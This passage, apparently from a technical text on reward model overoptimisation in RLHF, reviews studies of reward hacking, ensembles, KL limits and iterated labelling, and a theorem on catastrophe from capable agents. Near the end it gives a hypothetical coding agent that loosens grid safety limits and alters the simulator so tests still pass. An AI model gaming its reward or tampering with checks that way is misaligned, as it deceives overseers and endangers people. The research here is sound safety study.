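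They optimised the policy using best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning, and measured how far each method moved it by the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N sampling, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 3.6 for the best of 100 responses and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

With both methods, the gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the learned reward kept rising. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold reward well:

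best-of-N: *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly errors cancel it. The formulas also show when further optimisation leaves the policy no better than it was at the start. For best-of-N sampling, this happens when the KL divergence is four times its value where the gain peaks, and for reinforcement learning, when it is about 7.4 times that value. The team chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

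Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold reward a policy could reach. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, while training on the same ones four times didn't. The threshold is specific to this experiment, in which the reward model had to judge answers to a very wide range of instructions. The game-playing agent in an earlier section needed only about 100 comparisons because its reward model started with good features and had a simple distinction to learn.

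A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, so the larger policy did not exploit the reward model sooner. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and they warn that their formulas may fail for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward. Their design also treats the gold reward as correct by definition, so it leaves out any difference between what people choose and what they want, and would not detect the harm from the nurses' badly placed camera.

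### How much gain a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. In their model, each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability *p*. People compare M pairs of responses, chosen without any knowledge of the rewards. The policy may then move up to a KL divergence of K from a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Its average gain over the starting policy satisfies

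gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2*p*M)}).

The proof derives the two limits separately. For the limit from K, it uses a standard inequality. A policy that moves by a KL divergence of K can raise an average by at most K/*t* + *t*σ²/2, for any positive number *t*. The first term comes from the KL divergence, and the second comes from the spread of a bell curve. The sum is smallest when *t* = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

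The limit from M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2*p*M of those suit a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about other responses, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best compared response that suits the prompt. The best of *m* draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log *m*) above the mean. The 1 in the formula accounts for prompts that no compared response suits.

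The table shows the ceiling when every response suits every prompt (*p* = 1). The third column gives the KL divergence beyond which the data, rather than the KL limit, constrain the policy. The last column gives the best-of-N search that uses that much divergence.

| Comparisons | Ceiling on the gain | Largest useful KL divergence | Equivalent best-of-N search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.26σ | 5.3 | 550 |
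| 1,000 | 3.90σ | 7.6 | 5,400 |
| 10,000 | 4.45σ | 9.9 | 54,000 |
| 100,000 | 4.94σ | 12.2 | 540,000 |

Increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the ceiling by 27%. If only one response in 100 suits a given prompt, the ceiling for 1,000 comparisons drops to 2.47σ and the largest useful KL divergence drops to 3.0.

Aouad and colleagues also show how to get reasonably close to the ceiling. With M comparisons, people can compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which gives a complete ranking. If the comparisons are error-free, 1,000 of them are enough to rank 44 responses, the best of which is on average 2.2σ above the mean. With 100,000 comparisons, people can rank 447 responses, and the best is on average 3.0σ above the mean. For large datasets and a generous KL limit, this design achieves at least 1/√2, or about 71%, of the ceiling. The same formula holds when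 people make Bradley–Terry errors, although the guaranteed gain is smaller.

The formula's most important assumption is that rewards are independent, so learning about one response reveals nothing about another. But reward models are useful because they generalise. If the tray robot's reward depends on only two features, a few hundred answers about varied trips can determine both weights well enough to rank trips that nobody has compared, and the limit from M no longer applies. The formula is therefore more relevant to broad tasks, where few features carry over from one response to the next.

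### How well the formula fits

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on language models. They used a "gold" reward model with 70 billion parameters to label pairs of responses, 300 for each of 1,000 prompts. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 responses and used the trained reward model to select the best of N. They recorded the highest average gold reward over all values of N and fitted several curves to these peaks. The table shows R², the share of the variation that each curve explains.

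| Reward model and labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact labels | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, exact labels* | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

*This row uses a different method of optimisation, which makes each response more likely in proportion to the exponential of its learned reward.

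The results clearly rule out a gain that grows in proportion to M or √M, but they are much weaker evidence on whether it grows as √log M or log M. For the smallest model the two curves fit almost equally well, with log M fitting slightly better when the labels are noisy. With exact labels, √log M fit significantly better for the two larger models. The curves are hard to tell apart because they have nearly the same shape here. If we match them at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. The choice hardly matters for planning a labelling budget, since both curves imply that each tenfold increase in data brings a modest improvement.

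The researchers used no human labels and trained no policies by reinforcement learning. They used the gold reward to find each peak, but a developer who has only the learned reward can't see where the peak is. The fits allowed any starting level and slope, so they test the shape of the curve but not the height of the ceiling. The shape fitted even though the gold rewards for the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined closely did not follow a bell curve, which is somewhat reassuring.

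### Limiting how far the policy moves

This theory suggests letting the KL limit grow with log(*p*M), so a developer with ten times as much data could raise the limit by about 2.3. A lower limit wastes information, and a higher one lets the policy exploit errors with no prospect of further gain. Developers can't yet apply this rule directly, because *p* is unknown in practice and the true reward may peak well before the limit.

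How far an agent can safely optimise also depends on the algorithm. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling to achieve the same improvement. A KL limit of 7.6 allows a best-of-N search through thousands of responses, but might stop reinforcement learning soon after it starts. In their experiments, penalising KL divergence had the same effect as stopping training early, and did not produce a better policy at any given KL divergence from the initial policy.

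A policy can exploit some reward model errors even under a strict KL limit. Suppose a language model writes a meaningless response once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a score of 1,000. If training raises the response's frequency to one in 100, the average learned reward goes up by about 10. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, less than half that produced by sampling two responses and choosing the better one.

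In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this can happen whenever errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an error larger than *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. Some policies can then achieve arbitrarily high learned reward with a KL divergence close to zero and no gain in true reward. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty makes the true reward arbitrarily high. The bell-shaped errors in the first table are light-tailed.

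Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that would fool one of the models. A policy that used the best text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13, yet would raise its average learned reward by less than 0.03. This particular failure therefore seems unlikely for models like those, and capping the reward would prevent it. But they think the independence assumption fails in practice. If the errors depend on the response, as length bias does, the true reward can fall even when the errors are light-tailed.

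### Ensembles and their shared mistakes

A KL limit restricts good changes as well as bad ones. An ensemble of reward models can be more selective because it shows where its members disagree. Engineers can score each response by the members' average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The penalty used below is half the variance of the members' scores.

| Response | Scores from five reward models | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
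|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2.0, 2.0, 1.9, 2.1, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Bad answer that fools one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | 2.4 | 1.0 | −1.5 |
| Bad answer that fools every model | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The average ranks the second answer above the first. The two cautious scores correct this, but they still rank the third answer highest. They are a practical version of the pessimistic estimator described earlier.

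Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these scores with five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. A larger reward model supplied the labels, and in some runs they deliberately made 25% of the labels wrong. They saw no overoptimisation with either cautious score, even when choosing the best of 12,500 responses. Plain averaging did overoptimise in the runs with wrong labels. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% when the labels were correct and up to about 75% when some were wrong.

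Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The ensemble's cautious scores reduced it, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 20 times as large, which significantly reduced performance.

These favourable results may depend on the artificial labels. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences for two of their three tasks. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task. Reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two from different pretraining runs picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time.

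Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members had different pretraining seeds than when they had only different fine-tuning seeds. In a summarisation task with best-of-N sampling, a single reward model chose summaries that beat those from the starting policy 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. An ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds reached 87.3%, and one with different pretraining seeds reached 90%. Few teams can afford to pretrain a language model five times for an improvement of that size.

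The policies still exploited errors that every reward model in the ensemble shared. In the training data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained lists. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble, the share was about 50%. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the researchers rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. All the reward models gave high scores to these changes, so measuring disagreement between them did not reveal the errors.

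The 100-trip example shows how much shared errors matter. The true value of the chosen trip is 2.51/√(1 + *v*), where *v* is the variance of the error.

| Reward used to choose the trip | Variance of the error | True value of the chosen trip |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1 | 1.77 |
| Average of five, with independent errors | 0.2 | 2.29 |
| Average of five, with half the error variance shared | 0.6 | 1.98 |
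| Average of a huge number, with half the error variance shared | 0.5 | 2.05 |
| No error | 0 | 2.51 |

Once ensemble members share half of their error variance, five members provide most of the benefit that an ensemble can offer. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its average reward converges to the one that is best for that average, which includes any bias the members share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that a shared error remains exploitable after averaging if it favours some responses to a prompt over others. If the error raises the scores of all responses equally, it is harmless because it doesn't change which one wins.

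With a small dataset, an ensemble protects against mistakes that vary with the random seed, but offers little protection against a gap in the data that all the members fill in the same way. If the nurses never saw the robot use its horn excessively, all five reward models might assign high reward to excessive use.

### Staying close to known good answers

Another safeguard is to make the policy imitate good answers while it learns from comparisons. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain only one comparison, in which a person prefers *a* to *b*. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then needs only to make *b* very unlikely compared with *a*. A policy that chooses *a* half the time and *c* the other half fits the data perfectly, although *c* is the worst response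 and nobody has judged it. With an added reward for making *a* likely, the policy learns to choose *a* every time.

The method follows from a pessimistic argument, in which the policy is trained against a reward chosen to explain people's choices but give the policy a low score. The policy therefore gains little by moving to responses the data don't cover. Under suitable assumptions, this is equivalent to ordinary preference training with an added imitation term. Like the pessimistic estimator, the method has a guarantee that improves at the square-root rate and depends on coverage, but it is much easier to apply to a large neural network.

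The measured improvement was small. With GPT-4 as the judge, the new method beat plain DPO 56% of the time in one series of models and 54% in another. Each comparison used only 150 prompts, so the margin of error is larger than the advantage. The method also scored higher on two public chat benchmarks, though by only 0.15 percentage points on one of them. The clearest effect was on the preferred responses in the training data, which plain DPO made steadily less likely. The imitation term reduced this decline.

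Imitation is only as good as the answers being imitated, and the preferred answer in a comparison may be the better of two bad ones.

### Labelling what the new policy does

All the safeguards above work with a fixed dataset. Engineers can instead ask people about the new policy's behaviour, refit the reward model and continue training, as Christiano and colleagues recommended.

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit of training in rounds, with a new reward model for each. Splitting the same total distance *d* into *k* equal rounds increases the final gold reward by β*d* log *k*, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. This assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds and that the rounds' distances add up to *d*. New rounds correct the errors that grow as the policy moves, but not the ordinary noise that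 reduces α.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a small language model. Each round used comparisons on 1,000 instructions, labelled by a larger reward model instead of people. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and most versions of the method gained little after the third round. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Old comparisons remain useful because they stop a new reward model from repeating mistakes that an earlier one had learned to avoid.

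Restarting the policy from its original state in each round was also safer. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. However, restarting the policy discards what it has learned and limits how far each round can optimise the policy.

Choosing each comparison based on earlier answers can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. If the answers are error-free, a knockout tournament finds the best of 1,001 responses in 1,000 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 500,500. The tournament needs fewer because a response that loses is not compared again. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, the best of the 1,001 responses is on average 3.2σ above the mean, while their fixed design reaches only 2.2σ with 1,000 comparisons.

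In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report that, with real language models, their algorithm matched standard offline training on 200,000 labels using fewer than 20,000. The algorithm updates the reward model and the language model as answers arrive, and it chooses questions using an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. By extrapolation, they expect a thousandfold reduction in labels when their algorithm uses a million. The algorithm also differs from the offline method in other ways, so fresh labels may account for only part of the reduction.

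New labels don't always fix a bad policy. In the experiment by Tien and colleagues described earlier, the policy was still poor after 50 rounds of additional comparisons. Still, a hospital that can collect 500 answers should probably collect some of them only after seeing how the trained robot behaves. Watching the robot can reveal mistakes that an ensemble can't detect because all its members share them. For example, a nurse will notice at once if the robot hoots all the way down a corridor.

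### Very capable agents

In the experiments so far, the worst outcome was a poor answer or a failed task. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, 2026) ask when optimising an imperfect reward would lead to something much worse. They study an agent that knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest learned reward. The designer fixes the reward in advance, and it depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

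One way to define a catastrophe is as an outcome whose value falls below a threshold between two baselines. The higher baseline is an agent that knows nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes, such as a robot with an untrained neural network. It will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The lower baseline is a highly capable agent that pursues an arbitrary goal and may rearrange the world in ways that nobody wants.

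One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward is higher when there are fewer power cuts and when the code passes simulated safety tests. Most cuts happen because protective systems switch off equipment when a sensor reading is too high. The agent loosens the safety limits to reduce the number of cuts, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes, which an incompetent agent could not have made, increase both the reward and the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

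Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the true reward that the learned reward must contain to avoid catastrophe on average:

information ≥ (1 / attainability) × D.

Attainability is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome if it tried. D is a KL divergence that grows as the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal falls towards zero. If the threshold for catastrophe is 0.5 and the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal, with an allowance for its spread, is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. With an attainability of one in a million, the learned reward must then contain at least 2.3 million bits about the true reward. Each comparison supplies at most one bit, so people would have to make at least 2.3 million comparisons.

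Dividing by attainability accounts for the fact that any single good outcome may be impossible. The designer therefore needs a list of alternatives long enough to include one that the agent can achieve. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for a coding agent this list might contain millions or billions of outcomes.

The theorem assumes that rewards are unrelated to what the agent can achieve. It also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, as Aouad and colleagues assume for responses, so knowing that one blackout is bad tells us nothing about another. Marklund and colleagues partly relax the independence assumption by grouping outcomes that have the same reward. They then use the attainability of a whole group instead of that of a single outcome. They argue that this makes little difference, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together.

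That argument is weaker for broad groups. Suppose a group contains 1,000 outcomes, each independently possible in one environment in 1,000. The agent can then achieve at least one of them 63% of the time, so the multiplier in the theorem falls from 1,000 to 1.6. "The lights stay on" may be a group of this kind. The extended theorem also treats the groups as independent of each other, which rules out general lessons, for example that fewer near-collisions are better everywhere. Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective that current AI development produces, but this holds only if people's wishes are as fragmented as the theorem assumes. They clearly aren't for the tray robot, but it is much harder to be sure for an agent that can act across a national power grid.

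They also prove that, however little information the learned reward contains, there is some reward and some degree of optimisation with which an agent does better than one that knows nothing. This holds as long as the policies that look equally good to the uninformed agent differ in how well they actually perform. The result is consistent with the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured, but a designer can't use the proof to work out when to stop optimising.

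The main theorem doesn't cover rewards defined directly on an agent's actions, as in imitation, or rewards that people keep correcting. An agent that asks questions as it works needs answers only about the outcomes it could bring about, so nobody has to list every alternative beforehand. Marklund and colleagues consider this a promising way to reduce the risk without limiting what the agent can do, but they leave open when it would be enough to prevent catastrophe.
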